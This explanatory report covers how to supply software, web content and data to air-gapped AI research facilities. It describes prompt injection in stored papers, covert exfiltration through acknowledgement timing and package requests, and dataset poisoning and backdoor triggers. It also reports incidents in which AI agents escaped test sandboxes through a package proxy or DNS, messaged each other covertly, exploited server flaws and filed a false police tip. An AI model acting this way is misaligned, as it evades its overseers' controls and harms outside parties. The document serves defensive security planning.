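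Large datasets are different because machines can apply the same check to every record. A petabyte of web text, for example, can consist of billions of records in the same simple format. A 10-gigabit link delivers 1.25 gigabytes per second. If one scanning machine handles 100 megabytes per second, 13 machines can keep up with the link, so the link's speed may well limit the transfer. Nobody can read a petabyte, so these checks confirm that the records have the right form but do little to detect false ones that someone has planted.

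For the agent with the missing library, the delay depends mostly on staffing. The transfer takes under a second and the automatic checks perhaps ten minutes, but if a scanner raises an alarm at eight in the evening and the reviewer returns at nine the next morning, the agent loses 13 hours. A night shift at the import station would help this agent much more than a faster link. A developer might prefer an AI reviewer, which would remove most of the wait, but it would be reading material that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

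### What can still go wrong

One-way hardware controls which direction data travels, but not what the data does after it arrives. Two attacks show why this matters. In 2008, malicious software called Agent.BTZ spread from an infected flash drive to US military networks, including classified ones, and the Pentagon spent more than a year removing it. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, probably used removable media to reach computers without an internet connection at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, where it damaged centrifuges.

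Agent.BTZ could collect information for its makers, but needed a way to send it out. Stuxnet carried its instructions with it and could do its damage without contacting its makers. A strictly one-way inbound link would have prevented Agent.BTZ from reporting back over that link, but would not have stopped Stuxnet. In a research facility, the equivalent of Stuxnet might be a package that slightly alters experimental results, so that agents spend months pursuing a method that doesn't work.

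AI agents add a problem that classified networks didn't have when most of this guidance was written. Osborne Clarke's bulletin summarises advice from Britain's data protection regulator, which lists as risks corrupted training data and malicious instructions hidden in content that an AI processes. A sentence in a paper might tell any agent that reads it to skip a test or delete a file, and converting the paper to plain text would preserve that sentence. The import station can search for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can keep rewording them. The facility therefore has to limit what an agent can do after reading hostile instructions.

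The hardware's security also depends on the people who install it. BSI's certificate assumes a well-trained installer and a device that only authorised people can touch, and requires the maker to hand the module over in person. It covers only the module, so the computers at either end need their own evaluation. NATO's *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE* requires a separate security accreditation for every installation. Certification doesn't protect the facility if someone later runs an ordinary cable alongside the diode to make maintenance easier.

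Adding a second link that points outward can repeat the same mistake, because the pair can form a live two-way path even when each diode works as certified. NCSC and its partners call this an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side processes untrusted content and manages the traffic in both directions. Research results still have to leave the facility, so it needs an outward route that no program can use to answer incoming data automatically.

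Even acknowledgements that data has arrived can carry information. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Network Pump, a device that sends data inward and allows back only acknowledgements, which make transfers more reliable. A hostile program inside the facility could send information out by delaying some of them. If it managed one bit per acknowledgement and a thousand acknowledgements a second, leaking a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but leaking a two-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 16 seconds. A developer that wants to keep its research ideas secret, as well as its models, therefore needs a link that sends nothing back.

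## Stocking software packages

The missing library in the earlier examples would most likely come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of software for Python, the programming language of most AI research. A developer can supply packages to a sealed facility by copying all of PyPI, copying only an approved subset, bringing in machine images with the software already installed, or running a package proxy. Storage hardly affects the choice, because all of PyPI fits on three large drives. The choice depends more on how much unread code the developer will let in and what happens when an agent needs a package nobody expected.

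### A full offline mirror

Staff can start with Bandersnatch, a free program that copies PyPI to a server outside the facility. The first run creates a settings file, and the next run downloads everything after staff adjust the settings. Bandersnatch's *Mirror Configuration* explains how to make each later run write a list of new and changed files. Staff send only those files through the import station, and agents install packages from the updated copy on a server inside. Each list covers only one run, so if the outside copy updates twice between deliveries, staff need both lists or the copy inside will have gaps. *Air-Gapped Package Manager*, from the data-science software company Posit, describes much the same process, in which a downloader saves packages to removable media and staff load them onto a server inside.

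PyPI currently lists its total size as 43.6 terabytes, but published figures go out of date quickly. velodex's migration guide, *From bandersnatch*, gives 41.8 terabytes, while Posit's *PyPI Mirror* still gives "more than 20". A developer ordering disks should leave room for the total to double.

A few projects take up much of the space. Six projects consisting of TensorFlow's nightly test builds fill 1.8 terabytes. All the releases of PyTorch, the library behind most language-model research, take up 271 gigabytes. One edition of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of GPU routines, adds 88 gigabytes, and vLLM, which runs language models efficiently, adds 37.

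Research also needs software from other sources. Conda distributes compiled programs as well as Python libraries. Linux distributions such as Debian supply the operating system, and registries such as Docker Hub hold container images. In the table, the PyPI sizes come from the index itself, the conda and Debian sizes are rough estimates, and the Docker Hub figure dates from 2020.

| What staff copy | Size | Full load at 1 Gbit/s | Full load at 10 Gbit/s |
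|---|---|---|---|
| All of PyPI | 43.6 terabytes | 4 days | 9.7 hours |
| Every PyPI release of PyTorch, vLLM and one edition of cuDNN | 396 gigabytes | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| conda-forge, conda's main community collection | Probably tens of terabytes | Days | Hours |
| Debian for one type of processor | About 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| All of Docker Hub | About 15 petabytes | 3.8 years | 139 days |

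Copying all of Docker Hub makes no sense, but everything else in the table could cross a single 10-gigabit link within a few days.

Daily updates are small. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook, a website of guides for programmers, reports that PyPI held roughly 36 terabytes of live files around the time of a conference in May 2026. If that figure counts the same files as today's 43.6 terabytes, PyPI grows by a little under 40 gigabytes a day, which takes about half a minute to transfer over a 10-gigabit link. The outside copy can lag PyPI by up to an hour, so with nightly deliveries the agents' copy is never much more than a day out of date.

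Checking the update takes far more work. Publishers added 3.9 million files to PyPI in 2025, or nearly 10,700 a day. Running each file in the sandbox for five minutes would occupy 37 machines around the clock. Having a person spend ten minutes on each would take more than 220 full-time reviewers, while reviewing only the 2 per cent that raise an alarm would take about five. A full mirror is therefore practical only if the facility admits nearly all of its files without human review.

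### An approved subset

The velodex project estimates that most mirrors serve a working set thousands of times smaller than PyPI. An approved subset is meant to contain only that working set. Staff give the mirroring program a list of packages, and Bandersnatch can also filter by operating system, Python version, size or number of releases. The 10,000 packages in the earlier inspection example would be one such subset.

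If each of those packages has one new release a month, about 330 files arrive each day. Seven people could review them all, spending ten minutes on each file. That is still expensive, but a frontier developer could afford it, and somebody would at least have looked at each file.

The developer's own download records are probably the best guide to which packages to stock. Staff can add the dependencies of any research repositories they plan to import. Filters that keep only the newest releases are risky, because code from a 2024 paper may run only with package versions from 2024. Posit offers dated snapshots of PyPI for this reason, so a user can install the versions that were available on a given day.

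When a partial mirror fails, it is usually because the package list is incomplete. Staff approve a library and its direct dependencies but miss a package that one of those dependencies needs. The agent then finds the library in the mirror and tries to install it, but gets an error about the missing package.

### Machine images and Iron Bank

A machine image is a saved copy of a working system, including its operating system, libraries and settings. Staff build and test the image outside the facility, then bring it in. Each agent starts from a fresh copy, so most jobs don't need to install anything.

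The US Defense Department has for years run Iron Bank, a public collection of container images. Iron Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the collection at more than 1,000 images, all free to use and no larger than 20 gigabytes each. One version each of a thousand images at the maximum size would total 20 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry in 4.4 hours. The true total is surely much smaller, since few programs need 20 gigabytes.

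To add an image, a contributor first lists every file the build needs from the internet, with its address and hash. *Understanding the Pipeline*, by Platform One, the department's software programme that includes Iron Bank, describes the rest of the process. The system downloads the listed files, checks their hashes and builds the image offline, so the build can't fetch anything that wasn't on the list. Automatic tools then scan the image for viruses, known flaws and passwords left in by mistake. The system also lists all the components and signs the image. It rebuilds images every 24 hours with updated operating-system packages.

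An AI developer could copy most of this procedure. The offline build is especially useful because it exposes forgotten dependencies while the builder can still fetch them.

The Iron Bank team publishes an assessment of each container, and each user's own security officials decide whether to accept the image. The team says explicitly that it does not "authorize or approve" containers, though people often think of Iron Bank as a store of approved software. The team doesn't run the images either, so an image can pass every scan and still fail to work.

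Platform One's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* gives contributors 15 days to fix or mitigate a critical flaw that the scans find, 35 days for a high-severity one, 180 for medium and 360 for low. These deadlines work because vendors that want military customers have a reason to meet them. The volunteers who write many research libraries have no such reason, so an AI developer would have to do much of the fixing and mitigation itself.

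Iron Bank also serves only the department's level 2, which covers public and other low-sensitivity information. Its team hopes to extend it to levels 5 and 6, and level 6 covers secret material. Until then, anyone who wants these images on a classified network has to carry them in, as a sealed facility would.

AI software has begun to appear in the collection. The image vendor Chainguard announced that its contributions include PyTorch for AI training. But a research team usually needs many versions of PyTorch and the software it runs with. Five versions of PyTorch, four of Nvidia's GPU software and three of Python make 60 combinations, or 1.2 terabytes at 20 gigabytes each. A link can easily transfer that much data, but somebody has to build and test all 60 combinations, and an agent may still need a library that none of them includes.

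### A package proxy

A package proxy fetches any requested package it hasn't already stored, so staff don't have to predict which packages will be needed. It stores only packages that someone has used, and new releases are available within minutes.

velodex's *Serve a restricted or air-gapped network* recommends such a proxy over a full mirror, most of which nobody would ever install. In one of its two arrangements, a single machine has permission to contact approved outside hosts and all the others install through it. That is sensible for a restricted office network, but a network with that machine on it has no air gap.

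Anyone who takes control of a package proxy gains its connection to the internet. In the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI (2026), models in a test environment without direct internet access got out through its package proxy. An agent that took over an offline mirror could do real damage inside the facility, but it would be no closer to getting out. Better filters and faster patches make a proxy harder to take over, but an attacker who succeeds still gains the internet connection. Staff can still use a proxy on the outer side of the import station to collect packages on machines that no agent can reach.

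### One request, four outcomes

Suppose an agent needs a new library for training models, released last month. The installer first has to work out everything that the library depends on:

1. It reads the library's own list, which names PyTorch, a data-loading package and a component that speeds up calculations on the GPU.
2. It chooses a version of each that satisfies every requirement so far, then reads the lists that come with those packages.
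3. It repeats this until no new names appear. The full set comes to 60 packages.
4. For each package, it looks for a file that suits the machine's processor, operating system and version of Python.

It finds 59 suitable files, but none for the GPU component, which is compiled code (code already translated into instructions for particular hardware). Its publisher put only the source code on PyPI and keeps the compiled files on a separate website. This is fairly common with GPU software, because each version of Nvidia's tools can require its own build. PyTorch's developers also keep many of their builds on their own site.

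With a full mirror of PyPI, the agent gets the 59 files and the component's source code. If the facility has a compiler and Nvidia's development tools, the agent can build the component in a few minutes to a few hours. Some packages can still fail to install, because their build scripts try to download another file partway through.

If the facility stocks only an approved subset of packages, the library is probably missing because it is so new. The agent files a request, and someone outside downloads the library and its dependencies. If that person uses a laptop with a different operating system, the downloaded files may not run inside. The safest method is to install the library outside, on a machine identical to the ones inside, and bring in every file the installation used, including the compiled component.

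With machine images, the agent has to wait for a new image. The person building it works outside the facility, so they can fetch a missing component in a minute and test the image on the right kind of GPU before sending it in. Even a 20-gigabyte image takes only 16 seconds to transfer.

The proxy fetches 59 files in about a minute, but it also fails if its rules allow only PyPI. Staff can add the publisher's website to the approved list, but the live path then reaches one more external site, and the next library may need another.

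A facility that stocks only some of PyPI's packages can avoid many repeated requests by importing the dependency lists for all of them. The installer can then list every missing package at once. Without those lists, the agent discovers a missing dependency only after the package that needs it has arrived. If the chain is four packages long and each delivery takes a day, the agent waits four days instead of one. Some dependencies can be identified only during the build, but the lists would remove most of these extra rounds.

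For most research, the best stock is probably a combination of images for routine work, an approved subset of a few tens of thousands of packages, the dependency lists for everything else, and good compilers. With the compilers, agents can fill many of the gaps themselves.

### Poisoned packages

A larger stock is also more likely to include a package that someone has tampered with. The simplest way to tamper with a popular package is to steal its publisher's login. In July 2025 attackers sent publishers to a fake copy of the PyPI website, captured some logins and released two malicious versions of num2words, a package that writes numbers as words. That September, another phishing attack compromised packages with more than two billion downloads a week on npm, the equivalent index for JavaScript. PyPI (2025) reported at the end of the year that only just over half of its active users had a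 second login step that phishing can't capture.

Attackers repeatedly targeted AI tools in 2026. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, describes an October attack on LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many AI models. The attackers used stolen access tokens to submit and approve malicious versions, so requiring approval for each release wouldn't have stopped them. They released a malicious container image as well as a malicious package, so a facility that used only images could also have received malicious code.

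The next month, someone hijacked Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Markovic, 2026) reports that two releases on 17 November contained code that runs whenever Python starts, even if nobody uses the toolkit. The code searched for passwords and access keys, including those for Hugging Face, and requested new ones from cloud services. The toolkit kept working normally.

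OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that these releases came from the genuine publisher's account, so an import station that confirmed the source and compared the hash would have passed both versions. A developer that had already pinned the previous version was safe only until someone updated it.

Other attackers have found ways around a sandbox test. Antipov reports in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026), a Russian news article, that a worm infected npm and PyPI at once in September 2026. It activated only when someone ran the code normally, so a test that only installed the package would have missed it. In December, The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reported on packages that need particular dependencies to unlock their hidden malware. Testing each package alone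 would presumably miss these, so the station should install and run packages in the combinations that agents will use.

Most of this malware steals credentials. *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the group that poisoned the telnyx package in March also did this. Behind an air gap, the malware can't send the stolen credentials out. The malicious code in Microsoft's toolkit, for example, sent everything it had collected to an outside website in a single request, which would have failed. But a state could use the same stolen account to release a package that quietly corrupts experiments without needing an outside connection.

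### How long to wait before importing

The cheapest protection is to hold every release outside the facility for a week and then import only what PyPI still offers. Security companies examine new releases within hours, and PyPI removes the malware they find. PyPI (2026) reports that this removal now happens "in hours". Three companies caught the hijacked Microsoft toolkit. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that the attacker published both versions in roughly half an hour. PyPI quarantined both within a day or so, so a facility with a week's delay would not have imported either.

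An agent that asks for a library can usually work with last month's version, which is already in the facility. The delay in bringing in new packages only affects work that needs something released in the past week.

Waiting works less well against a patient attacker. Someone spent more than two years earning the trust of the xz project, which makes a file-compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and in 2024 added a hidden backdoor to the tool. An engineer noticed it, partly by luck, about five weeks after the first release that contained it, so a week's delay would not have kept it out. PyPI and the security companies also report removal times only for malware that somebody found.

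PyPI's small staff is another reason for caution. One and a half full-time employees handle feature development, security reports and daily maintenance, while agents are installing far more packages than people used to. A public index that accepts uploads from anyone isn't the extremely reliable source that RAND's strictest level requires.

The main argument against waiting is that new releases also fix flaws. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version, and AI has made that quicker. Real Python's guide *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* treats this speed as a reason for programmers to change how they manage packages. A week's hold would also use up nearly half of the 15 days that Iron Bank allows for a critical flaw. Iron Bank's request that contributors work with the latest version in each release series also weighs against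 waiting.

An air gap makes many of these flaws less urgent because attackers on the internet can't reach the affected machines, but the agents still can. A flaw in a plotting library gives an agent little it doesn't already have, but a flaw in the mirror's server, or in the software that keeps agents apart, could let an agent into systems it shouldn't have access to. So it makes sense to patch that kind of software within a day or two and let research libraries wait the full week.

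If the import station had a fast route for urgent fixes, attackers would label their poisoned releases as urgent fixes. The station can guard against this by comparing the new version with the old one. A genuine fix often changes a few dozen lines, which a person can read in an hour. If the supposed fix also adds a file that runs whenever Python starts, the reviewer has a good reason to reject it.

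Some malicious packages will still get in, and an offline mirror will keep offering them after PyPI has removed them, because removals on PyPI don't automatically reach it. The import station should therefore send in a list of withdrawn packages every day, before anything else. Staff inside also need records of which agents installed which packages. Iron Bank's component lists would help them identify the images that contain a bad package without opening every image. Deleting the package is quick, but repeating every experiment that used it could take weeks.

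### What a shared mirror still exposes

An offline mirror closes the route to the internet, but thousands of agents may share the server, and agents that the developer meant to keep apart can communicate through it. OpenAI found that this happened during the 2026 incident, when agents exchanged messages through the shared package service. They could have done so without an internet connection.

The most useful precaution is to stop agents from writing to the mirror. A simple read-only file server is enough for installing packages, and it offers much less to attack than a full package manager with user accounts, uploads and search. Similarly, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its controls so that no single compromised service gives access to other networks.

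Agents will still need a way to share the packages they write themselves. These packages should go in a separate store, with a check before each one becomes available to others. Their names should differ from any on PyPI. If two packages have the same name, an installer may pick the one with the higher version number, and an outsider could exploit this by uploading a package to PyPI with the same name and a higher version number.

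A shared mirror also spreads a bad package quickly. If an agent gained control of the server, it could replace PyTorch with its own version, and every new experiment would run it. The import station can guard against this by signing the list of approved hashes outside the facility. Each machine then checks what it receives against a list that nobody inside can alter. The weight enclave, the stricter zone where the frontier weights run, should have its own copy of the mirror with far fewer packages.

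Requests for missing packages are the one part of this system that sends information outward. Choosing one name from an index of a million conveys at most about 20 bits, so sending out a two-kilobyte description of a training method would take around 800 requests. A thousand agents could easily make that many in a day. Free-text requests would make this far easier, since a single paragraph could hold the whole idea. Agents should therefore pick names from the imported index. Staff should combine everyone's requests into one alphabetical list, remove duplicates, and limit the list's length before it goes to export review.

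## Stocking papers, web pages, datasets and outside models

A package lists the other packages it needs, so staff can work out most of what to fetch, but they have no similar list of the papers and web pages an agent will want to read next month. The practical solution is to store far more than the agents will open and give them a good way to search it.

### How a stored web works

Suppose an agent's training run crashes with an obscure error from cuDNN. On the open internet, the agent would search for the message and perhaps find a forum thread by someone who had fixed the same problem. To make that possible inside a sealed facility, staff set up a stored web in five steps:

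1. Outside the facility, a crawler (a program that downloads pages and follows their links) collects the pages. Staff can skip much of this by copying a release from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new crawl of the public web about once a month.
2. A cleaning program strips out menus, advertisements and scripts, and drops duplicate pages. It keeps the text, the address and the date of the copy.
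3. The pages cross the one-way link, and a server inside builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word.
4. A local search tool ranks the pages that match an agent's query and opens the stored copy of whichever one the agent picks. Links on that page lead to other stored copies.
5. Every night the crawler revisits pages that change often, and staff send in only what is new or different.

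Ranking depends largely on how rare each search word is. A simple formula gives a word the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the store and n is the number that contain the word. If a billion-page store has 100 million pages with "error" and 100,000 with "cuDNN", the weights are 1 and 4 (with base-10 logs), so pages about cuDNN come first. Modern search tools usually add a second index that represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, so an agent can find a thread that describes the same fault in different words.

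If an agent follows a link to a page that isn't in the store, the tool has to report the page as missing and stop. A tool that fetched the page from outside the facility would be a live path, for the same reason that a package proxy is.

Storing web pages locally also keeps searches private. On the live web, every query goes to a search company, and the largest, Google, develops frontier models too.

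### How much there is to store

arXiv, the free repository where most AI papers first appear, holds about three million papers. For most of them it offers the authors' source files as well as a PDF. The source files are text in which typed commands spell out the equations, so an agent can read the mathematics that a PDF loses when the import station converts it to plain text.

The sizes below are rough. Those for Common Crawl and the two training sets date from 2024 and 2025.

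| What staff copy | Size | Transfer at 1 Gbit/s | Transfer at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv as plain text | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| arXiv as PDFs and source files | 11 terabytes | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| One Common Crawl release, text only | 7 terabytes | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| One Common Crawl release, full pages | 90 terabytes | 8.3 days | 20 hours |
| FineWeb, a cleaned training set of 15 trillion tokens (word pieces) | 44 terabytes | 4.1 days | 9.8 hours |
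| DCLM-Pool, a raw set for research on how to clean web text | 370 terabytes | 34 days | 3.4 days |
| An open model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

Everything in the table, with twenty such models instead of one, comes to about 540 terabytes. That fits on 28 large drives or takes five days to transfer over a 10-gigabit link. Most facilities could leave out DCLM-Pool, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the total.

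Keeping the papers current takes almost no capacity. arXiv receives more than a thousand new papers on a typical weekday. With source files, they total about 5 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link carries in four seconds.

Inspection takes longer, as it does for packages, but machines can do nearly all of it. If each PDF takes ten seconds to convert, a hundred machines can convert all of arXiv in three and a half days. Models need a different check because some older file formats for weights can run code when a program opens them. The station can avoid this risk by accepting only formats that hold just numbers and labels.

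### OpenAI's offline training content

OpenAI makes the largest known use of a stored web. On 23 October 2026 it announced that all reinforcement learning of its frontier models now uses stored web content. Agents are barred from the live web in training and in most evaluations, 林 reports. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, quotes OpenAI's description of the collection as "a vast set of indexed and cached web content" and also mentions simulated versions of the internet.

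The models can still practise searching, browsing and working in web applications. They can also run code and operate a computer, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (虎嗅网, 2026). Each task's permissions determine which tools, files and services an agent can use, and agents permitted to work together can share some of them.

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that live internet access helps teach models web skills but also lets a capable, misaligned agent affect systems outside the company's control. OpenAI will keep restricting access until safeguards improve enough to justify widening it.

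OpenAI describes the change as containment for internal training and evaluation, which is only part of a research programme, and the company kept some outside connections for its own operations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, deals separately with internal deployment, when staff put a model to work, and lists alignment tests and close monitoring for that stage. A model doing research for the company would presumably do much of it then. So OpenAI has shown that it can train a model to use the web without access to the live web, but not that the model can then do a developer's research behind an air gap.

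Training is also easier to stock for than research, because people who design training tasks can save the pages first, write questions that those pages answer, and drop any question whose page turns out to be missing. A research agent's questions come from the work, and some will be about things nobody thought to save.

Ammon News reports that employees of frontier developers had called it nearly infeasible to train models in environments cut off from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said it is also difficult because thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, and the runs need a wide range of tools.

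OpenAI has now dealt with at least part of the engineer's objection. It probably avoided most of the drawbacks Adler described, because it took only the agents offline, not the researchers. A sealed facility would face those drawbacks. TechCrunch's article also left open whether models will learn as well from stored pages as from the live web.

### Anthropic's end to live web access in evaluations

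Anthropic had made a narrower change two weeks earlier. It had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations from the internet, and on 9 October it extended this to all internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that they will stay disconnected until the company has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop unwanted behaviour.

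The decision followed a review that began in July. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that its owners had put behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get round limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Europa Press, Claude used one of the forms to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

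Anthropic's decision covers evaluations, although its report also describes actions during the company's own everyday use of Claude. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was mainly protecting outside systems from its models. A sealed facility must also protect the weights from outsiders. The same stored copy of the web can serve both purposes, but a developer concerned only with protecting outside systems can leave connections in place that a thief could use.

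A stored web would have prevented the form from reaching the police, because a saved page isn't connected to the site it was copied from. It would also have made the link shorteners useless. A shortener stores a long address on its own server and returns a short one, so an agent that can only fetch pages can still use it to leave text on someone else's computer. The stored web's server only looks up the requested address in its own files.

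In many of Anthropic's cases, Claude had an ambiguous task or one it couldn't complete. Gaps in the store will make more tasks impossible, so agents need to know that reporting a missing item is an acceptable result. An evaluation that gives no credit for such reports will push them towards workarounds.

### What a store serves badly

New papers are the easiest material to supply. arXiv announces papers in daily batches, so with a nightly delivery the agents are about a day behind everyone else. A paper's code takes longer if it has to go through the one-week hold for new packages. In the meantime, an agent can read the paper and write its own version of the method the same day, then compare it with the original code when that arrives. Little AI research depends on information from the past hour, but the work that does needs the live web.

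Interactive sites are harder to copy than static pages. A saved page can show a form but can't process it, and recording every possible response soon becomes impractical, since a form with five menus of ten options each has 100,000 combinations. The usual substitute is a working replica with its own database. 虎嗅网 describes WebArena, an independent research project that supplies a shopping site, a forum, a content-management system and a platform for software projects, which developers can run on their own servers. If the task is to create a code repository, WebArena's test checks whether the right repository now exists on the site.

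Replicas are good enough for teaching an agent to fill in forms and recover from mistakes. They provide little evidence of how the agent would cope with a particular real site, whose owner may have redesigned it recently. A developer could also have a language model invent the site's responses, which would cover all 100,000 combinations. But an invented response may be false, so agents shouldn't use it as a source of facts.

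An air-gapped facility can't fully replace access to hosted models. For standard comparisons, staff outside can run 10,000 test questions through a rival's model and import the answers, which take up perhaps 20 megabytes. A facility can do that for every important model on the day it comes out. Recorded answers don't help when each question depends on the last answer, as when an agent probes a model for weaknesses. An open model can stand in if the agent is studying something most models have in common, but not if it is studying the rival's model in particular.

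Rare documents are the hardest to stock because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. They include old theses, manuals for discontinued hardware, and forum posts that solve very uncommon problems. Copying several Common Crawl releases helps, since each includes different pages, but crawlers don't get behind logins or paywalls. The agent has to request any document that is still missing and wait for it.

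The OpenAI agent that questioned a chatbot through DNS in September had run into this kind of gap. 虎嗅网 reports that the search tool it had been given found no match for its clues about a person, and that it tried other search engines before turning to DNS. It tested this route by asking for the capital of France, got the right answer and sent the clues, but it never identified the person.

When an agent requests a rare document, staff should import more than it asked for. If one page of a manufacturer's manual is missing, the others probably are too, and the whole documentation site may be only a few hundred megabytes.

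### Stored pages that give orders

Hostile instructions hidden in a paper or web page can work because a language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text and can't always distinguish them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background, that told AI reviewers to praise the paper. A full copy of arXiv made after that would include these instructions unless the authors had already removed them.

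Storage makes this attack harder in some ways. The attacker has to write the text before the crawl and can't see how any agent responds, so they can't adjust the wording. Staff can scan every page, then scan the whole store again when a better detector comes out. But a hostile page that gets through stays until someone removes it, and thousands of agents may read it in the meantime.

Hostile text that tells an agent to send files to a website fails behind an air gap, so an attacker would try something that works inside, such as having the agent hide a message in results that will later go out. Hostile text can also help bring in hostile code. A page might recommend a little-known library as the fix for a common error, and if enough agents request the library, staff may import it. Staff at the import station should therefore treat a burst of requests for an obscure package as a reason for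 suspicion as well as a sign of demand.

A program that displays each page and keeps only what a person could see will remove the crudest tricks, such as white text. The best protection against instructions in visible text is to separate reading from acting. One agent, with no tools, reads the paper and fills in a fixed form with the method's name, the dataset, the settings and the score. A second agent, which can run experiments, receives only the form. If the form accepts only numbers and names from a list, it leaves almost no room for an instruction. This works well for collecting results from hundreds of papers but badly for understanding a new idea, because the research agent then needs the author's own explanation. An agent that reads papers in full should have no access to the weight enclave and no power to approve its own results.

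### Poisoned datasets

An attacker can poison a dataset to change what a model learns from it, without writing any instructions. In 2023 a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that this could be cheap. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and everyone who uses them downloads the images again. When a website's registration expires, an attacker can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The team calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two well-known datasets for about $60.

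Even a much smaller share can have an effect. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a small number of planted documents. At every size tested, about 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The researchers chose this harmless effect because it is easy to measure. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could plant a subtle behaviour in a frontier model.

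Sampling won't find 250 documents in a crawl of 2.5 billion pages. They make up one page in ten million, so a reviewer picking pages at random would have to read about seven million for an even chance of seeing one. The import station therefore has to rely mostly on where a dataset came from and whether it has changed.

If the publisher recorded a hash of each file when it first built the dataset, staff can reject every file that no longer matches, which blocks the expired-website attack. Carlini's team also described an attack on Wikipedia, in which someone edits a page just before a scheduled copy is made, so volunteers don't have time to undo the edit. Staff can guard against that by comparing two copies made a few weeks apart and keeping only the text that appears in both. Neither method detects poisoned content that was already there when the hashes were recorded or the first copy was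 made.

For an important experiment, a developer can train two small models on datasets from unrelated sources and see whether they behave differently. Any difference might have an innocent cause, but staff can use it to decide where to look. A poisoned test set is easier to deal with because it is small. Agents can check ten thousand questions with known answers one by one.

### What import requests reveal

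The limits on package requests make it hard for an agent to smuggle out a message, but legitimate requests also reveal information about the research. Suppose that in one week staff download a dataset that hardly anyone else uses and forty papers on training models without backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a model's weights. An observer would learn that a frontier developer is taking the idea seriously. If similar requests continued for three months, the observer could guess that the early results were good.

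The observer might work at the site that hosts the data, since hosting companies can record which account downloads what. The staff who fetch the files work outside the facility, probably under weaker security, so a spy could also steal the list from them.

How much a request reveals depends on how many things the facility might have asked for. A request for one paper out of three million can reveal up to log₂(3,000,000), or about 21.5 bits. If the facility requests one of 3,000 bundles of a thousand papers, it reveals at most about 11.6 bits, and an observer learns the subject but not the paper. If it takes every new paper every night, its choices reveal nothing. Copying all of arXiv takes four seconds a night, so it is worth doing for this reason alone.

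Datasets and models are too large to copy in full, so staff need other ways to hide which ones they want. They can import on a fixed rule, such as every open model above a certain number of downloads. A developer that also has ordinary, connected research teams can fetch files through those teams' accounts, where the requests are a small part of the traffic. Random decoys help less than they seem to, because real requests cluster around a subject and an observer can pick out the cluster after a few weeks. A convincing decoy would have to be an entire imaginary project, with its own papers, datasets and models.

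The search tool's log of failed searches is the most revealing record, because it shows what every agent wanted and couldn't find. It is also the best guide to what the facility should stock next. People or agents inside should therefore read the log, decide what to add, and send out only the names of the bundles they have chosen.

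## Placing the compute for training experiments

A facility can import copies of papers and packages, but an experiment that needs 64 GPUs for two hours has to run on physical hardware, either inside the boundary or outside it. If the GPUs are outside, the agent's code has to cross the boundary to reach them, and the results have to come back in.

Compute shortages also last much longer than software shortages. The import station can bring in a missing library within a day or so, while new GPUs need buildings, power and cooling, which take months or years. A developer has to decide early how much of its research compute to put inside the facility, because it can't quickly add more if its estimate is too low.

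### How much compute goes to experiments

Sealing off only the big training run that produces each new model, and leaving the experiments on ordinary machines, would cover a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took 9.6 per cent of it. They put the share at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that nobody released. OpenAI's share also excludes rehearsals for a final run, which developers call "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, the research group that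 published these estimates.

These estimates are rough, cover only three companies, and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, because jobs crash or wait for someone to fix a bug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Spending is still the better guide for planning a building, because an idle GPU takes up as much room as a busy one.

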